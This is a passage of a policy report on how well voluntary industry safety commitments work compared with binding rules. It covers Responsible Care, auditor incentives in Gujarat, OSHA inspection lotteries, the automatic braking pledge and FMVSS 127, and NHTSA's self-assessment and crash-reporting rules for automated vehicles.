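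One remedy is an instrumental variable, a factor that makes a firm more likely to join but has no other connection with the outcome. Suppose two groups of plants are alike except that a quirk of regulation leads 50 per cent of the first group to join but only 30 per cent of the second. The first group has 1.8 accidents per 100 plants a year and the second has 2.0. The first group therefore has 20 more members and 0.2 fewer accidents per 100 plants, which implies that membership prevents one accident a year per 100 member plants. This estimate is right only if the quirk affects accidents solely through membership. Statistical tests cannot prove that an instrument is valid, though they can sometimes show that it isn't.

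Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, based some of their instruments for Responsible Care membership on conditions at a firm's other plants. For example, if local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care becomes cheaper for the whole company. If Dow joins, its Louisiana plant becomes a member too, although the pressure in New Jersey gives Dow no direct reason to change anything in Louisiana. The method would fail if Dow transferred the new equipment or know-how between the plants. They also used a firm's membership in the trade association before Responsible Care existed as an instrument.

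In their sample of 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, a simple regression linked membership to about 20 per cent more air pollution per employee. With the instruments, the figure dropped to between 3 and 5 per cent, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero, so most of the apparent harm came from the kind of firm that joined. Even at the most favourable end of the 95 per cent confidence interval, membership cut pollution by only 2 per cent. In their final estimates, from a larger sample of 3,278 plants, members' plants emitted 15.9 per cent more toxicity-weighted pollution than equivalent plants outside the programme.

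Before statistical adjustment, the trend favoured members, whose average pollution per employee fell by 11.8 per cent a year in the 1990s, against 2.6 per cent for non-members. The claim that membership increased pollution therefore depends heavily on the adjustment and deserves some caution. The claim that membership failed to reduce pollution is more secure, because Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found no significant average reduction in any of their many variations of the analysis.

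### Why accidents might fall when pollution did not

In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, the same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, reached a much more favourable result on safety. They linked 1,867 firms and their 2,963 plants to federal records of accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital. The plants had 304 such accidents between 1988 and 2001. They estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 member plants, a fall of 69.3 per cent.

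Their instrument was the share of hazardous air pollutants in a firm's toxic emissions. Federal law already required plants to control these pollutants, so a firm with a high share had to pay for the controls anyway, and the pollution part of Responsible Care cost it little extra. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that the share should not affect accidents directly, because equipment that cleans exhaust gases does not prevent falls or runaway chemical reactions. That is plausible, although a firm that emits many hazardous pollutants may also handle more dangerous chemicals.

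The size of the estimate is hard to accept. Member plants had more accidents than other plants, 1.59 per 100 a year against 1.12. The large reduction comes from the model's estimate that members would have had 4.31 without the programme, almost four times the rate among non-members. The estimates also contradict one another. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran looked separately at accidents that involved chemical processes or breaches of rules related to the code. The model estimates that members would have had 6.70 of these per 100 without the programme, which is more than its estimate for all accidents, even though these are a subset. Both reductions are significant only at the 10 per cent level, and the effect on fatal accidents is not significant.

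Matching members with non-members that had similar measured characteristics gave a smaller estimate of 0.66 fewer accidents per 100 plants, a fall of roughly 30 per cent. Matching cannot account for unmeasured differences between firms, but this estimate is easier to reconcile with the accidents that happened.

If Responsible Care did prevent some accidents, one explanation is that a firm bears much of the cost of its own accidents, while most of the harm from its emissions falls on other people. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran put the property damage from a chemical accident at $26 million, before liability or insurance costs. At that figure, even the smaller estimated effect would save a plant's owner about $170,000 a year. The figure is probably too high for this sample, because some accidents, such as fatal falls, may damage no equipment.

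But cost cannot be the whole explanation, because a firm that profits from preventing accidents has reason to do so without a code. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran add that senior managers often give too little attention to safety. Responsible Care made chief executives sign safety reports and answer to their peers at quarterly meetings, and it made plants audit themselves. These requirements could alert managers to cheap, profitable repairs. Cutting pollution usually required new equipment, which firms would still have had to pay for after managers noticed the problem.

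If the programme worked by drawing attention to profitable repairs, its advantage should fade as other firms discover the same repairs. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, applied a similar model to the years 1995 to 2010 and found no significant effect of membership on accidents. They suggest that the benefit was limited to the early years and early members, or that the rest of the industry caught up. This only weakly supports the explanation, because the result would also be expected if the original estimate was wrong.

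Binding law may also have contributed to the contrast. OSHA could fine members and non-members alike for unsafe conditions, and in 1992 it issued a standard on chemical process safety. Several of the pollutants that Responsible Care members had promised to reduce were unregulated. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran conclude that self-regulation works best as a complement to regulation. They could not test what the code would have achieved without the law, because the law applied to every plant in their sample.

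### Adding outside certifiers

Early critics of Responsible Care faulted its lack of outside checks. In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group, a campaign organisation, called 192 member plants with nine questions about policies that the code required them to make public. According to Li and colleagues, 58 per cent responded, and only 17 per cent of those answered every question. The association introduced reviews by industry peers in 1996, but when the group repeated its test two years later, only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to share the information.

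Andrew King, writing for the Tuck School of Business, recalled that the industry at first resisted his and Lenox's findings but then changed the programme's leadership, added outside verification and designed a system for disciplining members. From 2005 every member had to obtain a certificate from an independent body and renew it every three years.

Researchers measured the effect of third-party certification by subtracting the change among non-members after 2005 from the change among members. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes trends that affect both groups. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, applied it to 1,136 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no significant effect on accidents. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019)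 found no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants over the same years.

The accident data could easily have missed a real improvement. The 2014 version of Li and colleagues' study covered only 150 accidents over 16 years, about 55 of them at member plants. If certification had cut accidents at member plants by a fifth, there would have been about four fewer in the six years after 2005. Plants report emissions every year, so the lack of any effect on pollution is stronger evidence that certification achieved little.

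The theory predicted that outside checks combined with expulsion would make members safer than non-members. Responsible Care had outside checks, but as of 2014 the association had never expelled a member for breaking the code, so the prediction has been only partly tested. In addition, the certifiers examined management practices, and a plant with orderly procedures can still pollute heavily.

King and Lenox contrast this with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which was backed by a federal regulator. The institute twice gave its own assessment of a plant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. They cite a book by Joseph Rees, who judged the institute highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. Nuclear operators were also few and faced little competition, so the threat of a shutdown may not fully explain the institute's success.

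### Changing who pays the auditor

An outside auditor may have reason to please the firm it checks. In most markets for outside audits, including certification to the environmental standard ISO 14001, the firm chooses the auditor, pays the fee and receives the report. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested the effects of changing this arrangement in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

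In 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat began requiring its more polluting plants to hire auditors to measure their pollution three times a year and report to the state regulator. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but a proper one at a typical textile factory would cost around 40,000 rupees. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the readings.

Working with the regulator, Duflo and colleagues randomly placed about half of 473 plants under a new audit system for two years. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor from a central fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees in the first year. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, typically within two weeks. In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, while the least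 accurate earned 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as within the legal limit, and many of the false figures were just below that limit. The new system reduced such false reports by 80 per cent. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding auditors who were more honest.

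About six months after the last audits, Duflo and colleagues measured pollution at both groups of plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as closing a plant or having its electricity cut off, for readings far above the limit. Honest audits would probably have changed less if nobody had been able to act on them.

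Because the changes were introduced together, the experiment cannot separate the effect of random assignment from that of higher pay or repeat readings. Duflo and colleagues suspect that the changes depend on each other to work. A plant could bribe even a well-paid auditor if nobody repeated the readings, and repeat readings would do little if auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to get hired. They also warn that their results may not apply to other sectors or countries.

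### Random inspections

Government inspectors are not paid by the firms they inspect. They tend to visit dangerous workplaces, so simply comparing inspected workplaces with others would make inspections look harmful. California avoided this by choosing some workplaces in high-risk industries at random. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of these with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen. The inspected workplaces had 9.4 per cent fewer injuries. Levine (2012) told Congress that they also had 26 per cent lower injury compensation costs, with no detectable loss of sales or jobs.

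The same researchers later studied 13,251 US workplaces that OSHA had entered in lotteries for inspection between 2001 and 2010. In the analysis they had specified in advance, each inspection reduced injuries that kept people off work by 4 per cent, or 0.8 injuries, over about four years, according to *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by the study's funder, Arnold Ventures. The p-value was 0.07, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 7 times in 100. About a quarter of the workplaces that lost the lottery were inspected within the next three years anyway, which probably hides part of the effect.

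Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, estimated a larger reduction of 2.4 serious injuries per inspection, or 9 per cent, over five years. An inspection cost OSHA about $3,400, so the agency spent somewhere between $1,400 and $4,300 for each serious injury it prevented. This excludes employers' spending on repairs. Johnson and colleagues also calculated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where it was likely to help most.

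Li and Singleton (2017), in *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety*, compared workplaces just above and just below the injury rate at which OSHA put them on its priority list for inspection. The two groups were nearly identical, but those above the cut-off were much more likely to be inspected. Li and Singleton estimated that an inspection reduced injuries by about 20 per cent. This estimate applies only to workplaces near the cut-off, however, and a similar analysis of data collected in 2007 alone found a small and insignificant effect. The lotteries provide firmer evidence and suggest a modest reduction of perhaps 4 to 9 per cent.

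Most older studies of OSHA inspections had found little or no effect. The newer results, which come from planned visits, fit the earlier argument that enforcement is stronger when inspectors do not wait for someone to get hurt. They do not show that inspections work better than a voluntary code, because nobody has compared the two in the same industry.

### What carries over to software-driven machines

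Of the three technologies, factory robots are the closest match to what the inspection studies covered, because OSHA inspects the workplaces that use them. An inspector can find a missing guard beside a robot arm as well as beside a press. But the studies measured injuries of all kinds, so they cannot show how much robot injuries fell.

Discovering a flaw is more valuable when it is in software, because a company that learns of a flaw in its driving software can correct the whole fleet, whereas an inspector who finds a missing safety guard gets only one machine repaired. But the company's next update can also introduce a new flaw across the fleet, which makes past approvals less valuable. A three-year certificate, as in Responsible Care, would therefore be weak evidence about the software a car is running today.

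The Gujarat reforms would transfer most easily to crash reporting. In Gujarat, engineers could return to the same outlet and measure the same pollutant. A regulator could similarly check a sample of a company's crash reports against police records, insurance claims and the vehicle's own recordings. A safety case is harder to check this way because much of it is judgement. Still, the UN rules on driverless cars require external audits, and authorities that adopt the rules could themselves assign the auditors and pay them from a common fund.

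There are too few robotaxi companies for a study like those of Responsible Care. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran had data on 304 accidents in nearly 24,000 plant-years and still could not estimate the effect of membership precisely. A regulator could more easily run an experiment within companies, for example by choosing at random which depots to inspect or which vehicle logs to examine.

If the explanation for the difference between accidents and pollution is right, companies should make the most voluntary effort to prevent harms they would have to pay for. A robotaxi operator usually owns the damaged car, faces the injured person's claim and loses customers after a crash. But when its car blocks a fire engine, most of the harm falls on whoever was waiting for help. Makers of Level 2 systems have a weaker motive than robotaxi operators to prevent crashes, because the supervising driver may take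 much of the blame.

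## The automatic braking pledge: a voluntary commitment that was measured

The automatic braking pledge is the case most often cited for trying voluntary coordination before binding rules. Unlike Responsible Care, which set no targets for results, it had a target that anyone could count. In March 2016 twenty carmakers, with more than 99 per cent of the US market, promised to fit automatic emergency braking to nearly all their light vehicles by the production year starting in September 2022. All twenty did so.

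### What the carmakers promised

Automatic emergency braking uses radar, cameras or lasers to detect an imminent collision ahead. It warns the driver and, if the driver does not react, applies the brakes. A related function, dynamic brake support, adds force when the driver brakes too gently. The pledge covered the warning and the automatic braking but not brake support.

NHTSA and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers, brokered the agreement. The standard was modest. According to IIHS (2016), a system qualified if it slowed the car by at least 10 mph in one of two track tests, run at 12 and 25 mph, or by at least 5 mph in both. A car that approached the target at 25 mph and hit it at 15 mph therefore passed.

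"Nearly all" came to mean 95 per cent of a company's production. Companies had two more years for vehicles with manual gearboxes and three more for vehicles between 8,501 and 10,000 pounds, such as large pickups and vans. Every year each company reported how many vehicles it had built and how many complied, and NHTSA and IIHS published the shares by company. The companies vouched for their own figures, and Prakash ranks this kind of check as the one outsiders trust least. But these figures were easy to verify. IIHS tested braking systems on its own track, and Consumer Reports, a product-testing organisation, recorded which models had automatic braking as standard.

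In January 2016 three consumer groups, including the Center for Auto Safety, petitioned NHTSA for a binding standard instead of a pledge. They argued that the technology was mature, that nobody could enforce a pledge, and that this one was weaker than tests NHTSA already used in its safety ratings. The head of the Center for Auto Safety said the pledge's requirements were too weak to save many lives, if any (Lowy, 2016, *Automakers agree to put automatic braking in cars by 2022*). Public Citizen's *Consumer Advocates Sue NHTSA for Ignoring Automatic Emergency Braking Petition* reports that the petitioners later sued because the agency had not responded.

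NHTSA denied the petition in January 2017. The agency gave two main reasons in its Federal Register notice (2017): a new standard often takes six to ten years to reach all new vehicles, and a standard written too early might hold back better versions of the technology. It left open the possibility of a rule if the pledge fell short.

### Adoption year by year

The table shows the percentage of light vehicles that met the pledge's terms at seven of the companies, for production years ending on 31 August. The figures come from yearly reports by NHTSA and IIHS.

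| | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toyota | 56 | 90 | 92 | 97 | 97 | 95+ | 95+ |
| Honda | 30 | 61 | 86 | 94 | 96 | 93 | 100 |
| Hyundai | 9 | 18 | 78 | 96 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| General Motors | 20 | 24 | 29 | 47 | 58 | 73 | 98 |
| Mitsubishi | 3 | 6 | 5 | 39 | 92 | 99 | 100 |
| Fiat Chrysler (later Stellantis) | 6 | 10 | 10 | 14 | 43 | 96 | 96 |
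| Jaguar Land Rover | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 75 | 99 |
| Signatories that had reached 95% (of 20) | 2 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 12 | 15 | 20 |

Companies could stop reporting once they reached 95 per cent, so a few entries, such as Stellantis's for 2023, repeat an earlier figure. Those figures may be out of date, since a company can fall back below the target, as Honda did because of supply problems a year after meeting it in 2021.

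Across the industry, the share of new vehicles with automatic emergency braking rose from less than a third in 2017 to about half in 2018, according to NHTSA's *10 automakers equipped most of their 2018 vehicles with automatic emergency braking*. By August 2020, half the signatories had fulfilled the pledge, at least two years before the deadline. IIHS's *10 automakers fulfill automatic emergency braking pledge ahead of schedule* (2020) also listed five companies below 50 per cent: Maserati at 48, General Motors at 47, Mitsubishi at 39, Fiat Chrysler at 14 and Jaguar Land Rover at zero.

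Jaguar Land Rover's figure of zero is misleading. IIHS's *Four automakers meet automatic emergency braking commitments ahead of 2022 target* (2019) noted that Consumer Reports found automatic braking was standard on 92 per cent of the company's 2020 models, but none of those vehicles met the pledge's terms. Some of the rise to 60 per cent in 2021 may therefore reflect small changes to existing systems or paperwork rather than the addition of automatic braking to more vehicles.

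The slowest companies caught up late and quickly. Stellantis went from 43 to 96 per cent in a single year, according to IIHS's *Three more automakers fulfill pledge to make autobrake nearly universal* (2022). The only companies still short of the target with one year to go were Kia, which had nearly reached it, and General Motors, Jaguar Land Rover, Porsche and Maserati, which were at between 70 and 75 per cent. None of those four had gained more than 15 percentage points in the previous year, but in the final year each gained at least 24 and finished between 96 and 99 per cent, according to IIHS's *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles* (2023).

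This bunching at the deadline is the best evidence that the pledge changed what companies did, because a company responding only to customer demand would have had no reason to hurry that year. The evidence isn't conclusive, since supply shortages may have been easing and Congress had by then ordered NHTSA to write a binding rule.

### The heavier vehicles

Progress was much slower for vehicles above 8,500 pounds. In the 2023 report, Mercedes-Benz and Nissan had equipped all their vehicles in this class, Ford 78 per cent, Stellantis 47 per cent and General Motors 6 per cent. Yet General Motors had already met the final target, two years before the production year in which it was due.

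NHTSA's fact sheet on the pledge (2016) described a promise to make automatic brakes standard on "virtually all trucks" in the heavier class. In their later reports, however, the companies applied the 95 per cent threshold to their whole production up to 10,000 pounds. A company that built a million vehicles, 50,000 of them heavy, could therefore meet the threshold with no automatic brakes on the heavy ones, as long as it equipped all the rest.

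On 2 December 2026, IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) announced that all five companies that make heavier vehicles had met the target. Stellantis fitted automatic braking to all of its heavier vehicles in the year to August 2026, and Mercedes-Benz and Nissan also fitted it to all of theirs. IIHS gave no final share for Ford or General Motors.

Stellantis was the only one of the five that still missed the combined threshold in 2023, so only it had more to do under the pledge. General Motors had the same technology on 98 per cent of its lighter vehicles and needed to do nothing further. The pattern fits companies doing only what the pledge required, though heavy trucks may be harder to equip and their buyers may care less about safety ratings.

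### How many crashes the pledge prevented

In December 2019, IIHS forecast that the pledge would prevent 42,000 crashes and 20,000 injuries by 2025. It repeated this forecast unchanged for years.

The original forecast, from 2016, was that the pledge would prevent 28,000 crashes and 12,000 injuries. It assumed that qualifying systems would cut rear-end crashes by 40 per cent, and that the pledge would bring automatic braking to new cars about three years sooner than regulation, because NHTSA could not realistically have had a rule in force before 2025. By 2019 IIHS was using a cut of 50 per cent, which alone would raise the forecast to 35,000 crashes and 15,000 injuries. IIHS did not explain in its announcements what accounted for the other 7,000 crashes and 5,000 injuries in its later forecast, though faster adoption than it first expected is a plausible explanation.

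The estimate depends most on the share of cars that would have had automatic braking with neither a pledge nor a rule, and IIHS gave no figure for this share. Suppose carmakers sell 15 million vehicles a year and 98 per cent have automatic braking. The pledge added it to 11.7 million vehicles a year if 20 per cent of all vehicles would have had it anyway, but to fewer than 2 million if 85 per cent would have.

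The pledge's effect can't be measured against a control group, because the signatories were almost the entire market. But the technology seems to have been spreading already. Lowy reported that 17 of the 194 most popular models on sale in March 2016 had automatic braking as standard and another 71 offered it as an option. In a production year that began less than six months after the pledge, Mercedes-Benz equipped 96 per cent of its vehicles and Toyota 56 per cent, decisions that must mostly have been made before the pledge.

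The spread of pedestrian detection also suggests that basic braking would probably have spread without the pledge, although the slowest companies might have taken longer. The pledge did not cover pedestrian detection, but IIHS made it a condition of its safety awards, and by 2023 a Consumer Reports official described it as typical of the systems on new vehicles.

The pledge was also not especially quick. Almost seven and a half years passed between the announcement and the end of the production year in which the last company complied. That is within the six to ten years that NHTSA had given as a reason not to write a rule.

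### FMVSS 127, the binding rule

In November 2021 Congress ordered the Department of Transportation to require automatic braking on all new passenger vehicles. NHTSA issued the standard, FMVSS 127, in spring 2024, and it requires far more than the pledge did.

| | 2016 pledge | FMVSS 127 |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 95% of each company's production | Every new vehicle up to 10,000 pounds |
| Car ahead | Slow by 10 mph in a test at 12 or 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both | No contact in tests at up to 62 mph |
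| Pedestrians | No requirement | No contact in tests, in daylight and in darkness |
| Needless braking | No requirement | Two tests for false activation |
| Deadline | Production years starting September 2022 to September 2025 | September 2029; NHTSA proposes 2031 |

A car at 62 mph has about six times the kinetic energy it has at 25 mph, so the rule addresses crashes that are much more likely to kill. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) reports NHTSA's estimate that the rule would save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year. That is more injuries prevented each year than IIHS forecast for the pledge in total up to 2025, and the IIHS forecast did not include any deaths prevented. The estimates were calculated differently, but the gap is wide enough to show that the pledge's low standard left out large safety benefits.

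The carmakers' trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, asked NHTSA to reconsider the rule and allow light contact at low speeds. It also wanted a car to pass if it succeeded in, for example, five out of seven test runs. It pointed out that only one vehicle in NHTSA's 2023 research had avoided contact at every speed and in every scenario, and that even this one had failed some runs of the hardest test. NHTSA (2024) replied that this vehicle cost less than the market average and that the law allows the agency to set standards that force improvements in technology. It also cited IIHS tests at about 43 mph, in which the share of vehicles that avoided the target on every run rose from 10 per cent for the 2023 model year to 56 per cent for 2024.

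The Alliance objected to the stricter, binding target partly on the grounds that carmakers had designed the test vehicles only to meet the voluntary 2016 pledge.

NHTSA made minor changes and rejected the rest, and the Alliance for Automotive Innovation sued on 17 January 2025. The Alliance said it supported automatic braking and objected only to a rule that widely used braking technology could not meet. Its *Automakers Seek Repeal of Biden Department of Transportation’s Flawed Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025) said the no-contact requirement would make cars more expensive, frustrate drivers and have unsafe side effects. It also cited the forecast of 42,000 prevented crashes as a success of the voluntary approach.

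No court has ruled on these claims. The new administration froze pending regulations three days after the suit, and in February 2025 the court put the case on hold at the government's request. The federal agenda later listed the plan to amend the rule as a deregulatory item (Sidley, *The Department of Transportation’s 2026 Regulatory Agenda*, 2026). On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed to move the main deadline from September 2029 to September 2031 and give small manufacturers an extra year. The 2029 date stands until NHTSA finalizes the change.

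NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* attributes the delay to the technology not advancing as much as expected. Preliminary tests of 2025 models found that cars still struggle to avoid contact at high speed and in poor light. These findings can be reconciled with the progress NHTSA described two years earlier, since the IIHS results it relied on at the time only covered speeds up to about 43 mph. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) called the delay unnecessary after a lead time of more than five years. The group also found it odd that the same department was hurrying to deploy driverless cars, which depend on automatic braking.

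### The European mandate

The European Union legislated earlier and set a less demanding standard. Its 2019 regulation required automatic braking on new car designs from July 2022 and on every new car from July 2024. Detection of pedestrians and cyclists became mandatory two years later in each case, so it has applied to every new car since July 2026. The Alliance told Congress it would accept the European approach, which allows a system to reduce the severity of a crash without always preventing it.

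The American pledge was slightly faster for basic braking. Its signatories had fitted it to more than 95 per cent of their light vehicles by August 2023, almost a year before the European duty covered all new cars. European law is at least three years ahead on braking for pedestrians, and will be five years ahead if NHTSA's extension goes through. The European dates also suggest that NHTSA's guess of 2025 for a basic American rule was reasonable. Much of the delay to FMVSS 127 therefore seems to come from its demanding requirements and a change of government, more than from its being binding.

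### Why the pledge worked

The maturity of the technology probably mattered most. Nearly half of popular models already offered automatic braking in 2016, so the companies were promising to fit an existing product to more cars. The industry made no such promise for braking at highway speeds or in the dark, where the technology was not ready, and it went to court over the rule.

A simple count made it easy to see which companies were falling short, but publicity alone changed their behaviour slowly. In December 2019 a Consumer Reports official said that General Motors, Fiat Chrysler, Mitsubishi and Jaguar Land Rover were letting their customers down, and warned that continued delay would show the need for mandatory standards. A year later Fiat Chrysler had gone from 10 to 14 per cent and Jaguar Land Rover had made no progress. The big gains came as the deadline approached, and the record on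 heavier vehicles shows that the companies paid attention to exactly what the count included.

Safety ratings explain why so many companies did more than they had pledged. IIHS gives its Top Safety Pick awards only to cars that do well in its tests, and carmakers want the awards because they help to sell cars. By 2019 many braking systems fitted as standard earned the higher of IIHS's two passing grades, although the lower one satisfied the pledge. When most cars passed, IIHS dropped the old braking test from its award criteria, added a night-time pedestrian test and then introduced a harder test at higher speeds. By early 2025 most of the 30 vehicles it had evaluated rated good or acceptable, according to Auto Dealer Today's *Emergency Brakes Make Big Strides* (2025). NHTSA's ratings were a weaker incentive at first because, from the 2018 model year, they noted whether a car had automatic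 braking but did not count it towards the overall score.

The effect of a possible rule is harder to isolate. Twelve of the twenty companies had reached the target by August 2021, when NHTSA had only reserved the right to issue a rule. The other eight finished after Congress had ordered a standard, so nobody can separate the effect of the coming standard from the effect of the pledge's deadline. The proposed extension to 2031 may provide a cleaner test. If braking at high speed and at night improves quickly while the rule is on hold, ratings and competition will be the main reason.

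## Compliance counts: how many did what was asked

All twenty signatories of the braking pledge, a small and closely watched group, did what they promised. Other requests and orders went to larger or less visible groups, and compliance with them was as low as about one flight in fourteen. Calculating a compliance rate requires knowing how many companies, machines or flights should have complied, and for some of the most important rules nobody knows that number.

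### Self-assessments by driverless-car developers

Since 2017, NHTSA has invited ADS developers to publish a Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment (VSSA), which has 12 suggested elements. Five concern the driving itself: system safety (the engineering process for finding hazards), the operational design domain (the roads, speeds and weather the system is built for), object and event detection, the fallback when something fails, and validation methods. Another five are the human-machine interface, cybersecurity, crashworthiness, the vehicle's behaviour after a crash, and data recording. The last two are consumer education and compliance with federal, state and local law.

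Each company chooses the layout and wording of its assessment and does not have to include test results. According to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025), an assessment takes about 600 hours of work, worth roughly $70,600. That is a trivial sum for a company developing a driverless car.

Even so, take-up was slow. *Few Automakers Reported On Self-Driving Car Safety To White House* (Leon, 2018) reported that by September 2018 only General Motors, Ford and Waymo had published anything, while dozens of other companies were testing self-driving cars. If "dozens" means at least 24, no more than one developer in nine had responded. An Uber test car had killed a pedestrian in Arizona six months earlier, but even that notorious accident had not yet prompted most companies to publish.

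By early 2019, twelve companies had published safety self-assessments. NHTSA's *U.S. Department of Transportation Recognizes Companies for Publicly Releasing AV Safety Self-Assessments* lists them, and Apple, Bosch, Mercedes-Benz and Zoox were among the newer additions. In 2018 Congress was considering two bills that would have required companies to submit safety evaluations. The House had already passed one, but neither became law. The prospect of a law may have encouraged some of the twelve to publish, though the department was also urging companies to do so and praising those that did.

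The best estimate of the share of developers that had published assessments dates from October 2024. NHTSA combined its own index of assessments with California's list of permit holders and the companies that had filed ADS crash reports, then removed those no longer operating in the United States. Of the 59 developers left, 27 (46 per cent) had published after seven years. But two of the 27 had only a web page and four had links that no longer worked, so the public could open structured assessments from 21 of the 59, or 36 per cent.

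The current index, NHTSA's *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment*, lists 26 companies and names nine more, including Uber, Lyft and Argo AI, whose links NHTSA removed as inactive. Not all of the 26 are active developers. Apple dropped its car project in 2024, and Nuro bought Ike, a truck developer, in 2020. Volkswagen said in 2018 that it would publish an assessment when the time was appropriate, and it has since done so. Toyota and Honda, which had not published by then either, are still missing, as is Tesla.

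The documents' contents are harder to quantify. In 2018 John Simpson of Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, told reporters that the first three resembled "slick marketing brochures" more than evidence of tests passed. NHTSA's own description is similar. It calls the assessment an opportunity for companies to showcase their approach to safety without revealing proprietary information. Inclusion in the index does not imply federal approval.

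Two expert bodies called for a stronger programme when NHTSA sought to renew it in 2024. IIHS pointed out that companies did not have to explain in their assessments how outsiders could get the crash and mileage data needed to test their safety claims. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot make rules, wanted NHTSA to make the assessments compulsory and evaluate them continually. NHTSA replied that changing the 2017 guidance was outside the scope of the renewal, and it left the assessments' contents and voluntary status unchanged.

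The agency also knew of no company among the 27 that had updated its full assessment, so the older ones are weak evidence about today's software. Some states consult the assessments when they issue testing permits, which gives developers a reason to write one. But the 46 per cent figure counts any company that published an assessment once, in whatever form it chose.

### Crash reports under the Standing General Order

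The Standing General Order (SGO) of June 2021 was NHTSA's first requirement to report crashes of automated vehicles as a class. Before then, the agency learned of these crashes from news stories, police referrals and companies that chose to report them.

NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* applies only to the manufacturers, developers and operators it names. It covers crashes where an automated driving system (ADS) or a Level 2 driver-assistance system was in use at any time in the preceding 30 seconds. Companies must report any such crash in which someone died or went to hospital, an air bag deployed, or the vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For an ADS, they must also report crashes that led to a vehicle being towed or to property damage above a set amount.

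NHTSA loosened its crash reporting rules in June 2025. Companies previously had one day to report a serious crash and had to file an update on the tenth day. They now have five days, and they report minor crashes monthly. NHTSA also added a property damage threshold for minor ADS crashes. When a crash involves two reporting companies, usually only one has to file, and updates are due only when there is new information. NHTSA said that the crashes it no longer requires companies to report had rarely led to any follow-up, and that most crashes that were reportable before still are. People disagree about who benefited from the changes.

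Compliance is harder to check now that companies file only when they have something to report. They used to file every month, even if they had no crashes, so a missing form was noticeable. Now a company that files nothing may have had no crashes to report, or it may have failed to report one.

From mid-June to the end of 2025, companies reported 517 crashes involving ADS and 787 involving Level 2 systems, about 200 a month in all. NHTSA says its follow-up with companies contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls between June 2025 and July 2026. This is the agency's own account, and some of the defects might have come to light anyway. Still, a recall obliges a manufacturer to fix something, which is closer to a safety result than a published self-assessment. Self-assessments need not contain any crash data, so they could hardly have had the same effect.

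We can't calculate a compliance rate from any of this because nobody knows how many reportable crashes took place. The gap between reportable and reported crashes is probably small for robotaxis, which record a great deal of data and belong to the company that must report. Most Level 2 cars belong to private owners, and some send little data to the manufacturer. A company must report a crash only once it receives notice of it, so a manufacturer that learns of crashes only through complaints can comply fully and report very few. A manufacturer with good data links will report more crashes and look worse as a result.

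#### Late, incomplete and missing reports

Tesla's case shows that a company can file reports and still fall short. In August 2025 NHTSA opened an audit after finding that Tesla had submitted many reports several months or more after the crashes. According to Claims Journal (2025), Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection and said it had fixed the problem. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), a letter sent that October, lists more than 100 possibly late reports and requests an explanation for each. It makes no finding that Tesla broke the order.

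NHTSA also asks why Tesla had not reported a crash that killed four people, citing a newspaper article about the crash. The agency could identify the late reports by comparing dates on Tesla's own forms, but when a company never files a report, the agency has to learn about the crash from another source, such as the news.

In October 2023 a car run by the robotaxi company Cruise struck a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. The car stopped, then moved off again and dragged the person about 20 feet. Cruise's one-day and ten-day reports did not mention the dragging, and the company corrected the record on 3 November. NHTSA's *Consent Order*, which both sides signed in September 2024, records that Cruise had given the agency a video of the dragging before filing the first report. Cruise paid a $1.5 million penalty for the omission and, after reviewing all its earlier reports,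 added details to four others.

Under current limits, the penalty was far below the overall ceiling but close to the daily maximum for violations of that length. The law now allows up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a ceiling of about $139 million for a related series. Cruise's first report was deficient for 31 days and its second for 23, which at the daily maximum comes to $1.505 million, almost exactly what Cruise paid. The order does not show how the parties arrived at the sum, but it seems that a company that omits a fact and corrects it within a month cannot owe much more than this. The ceiling matters only for violations that are numerous or last for years.

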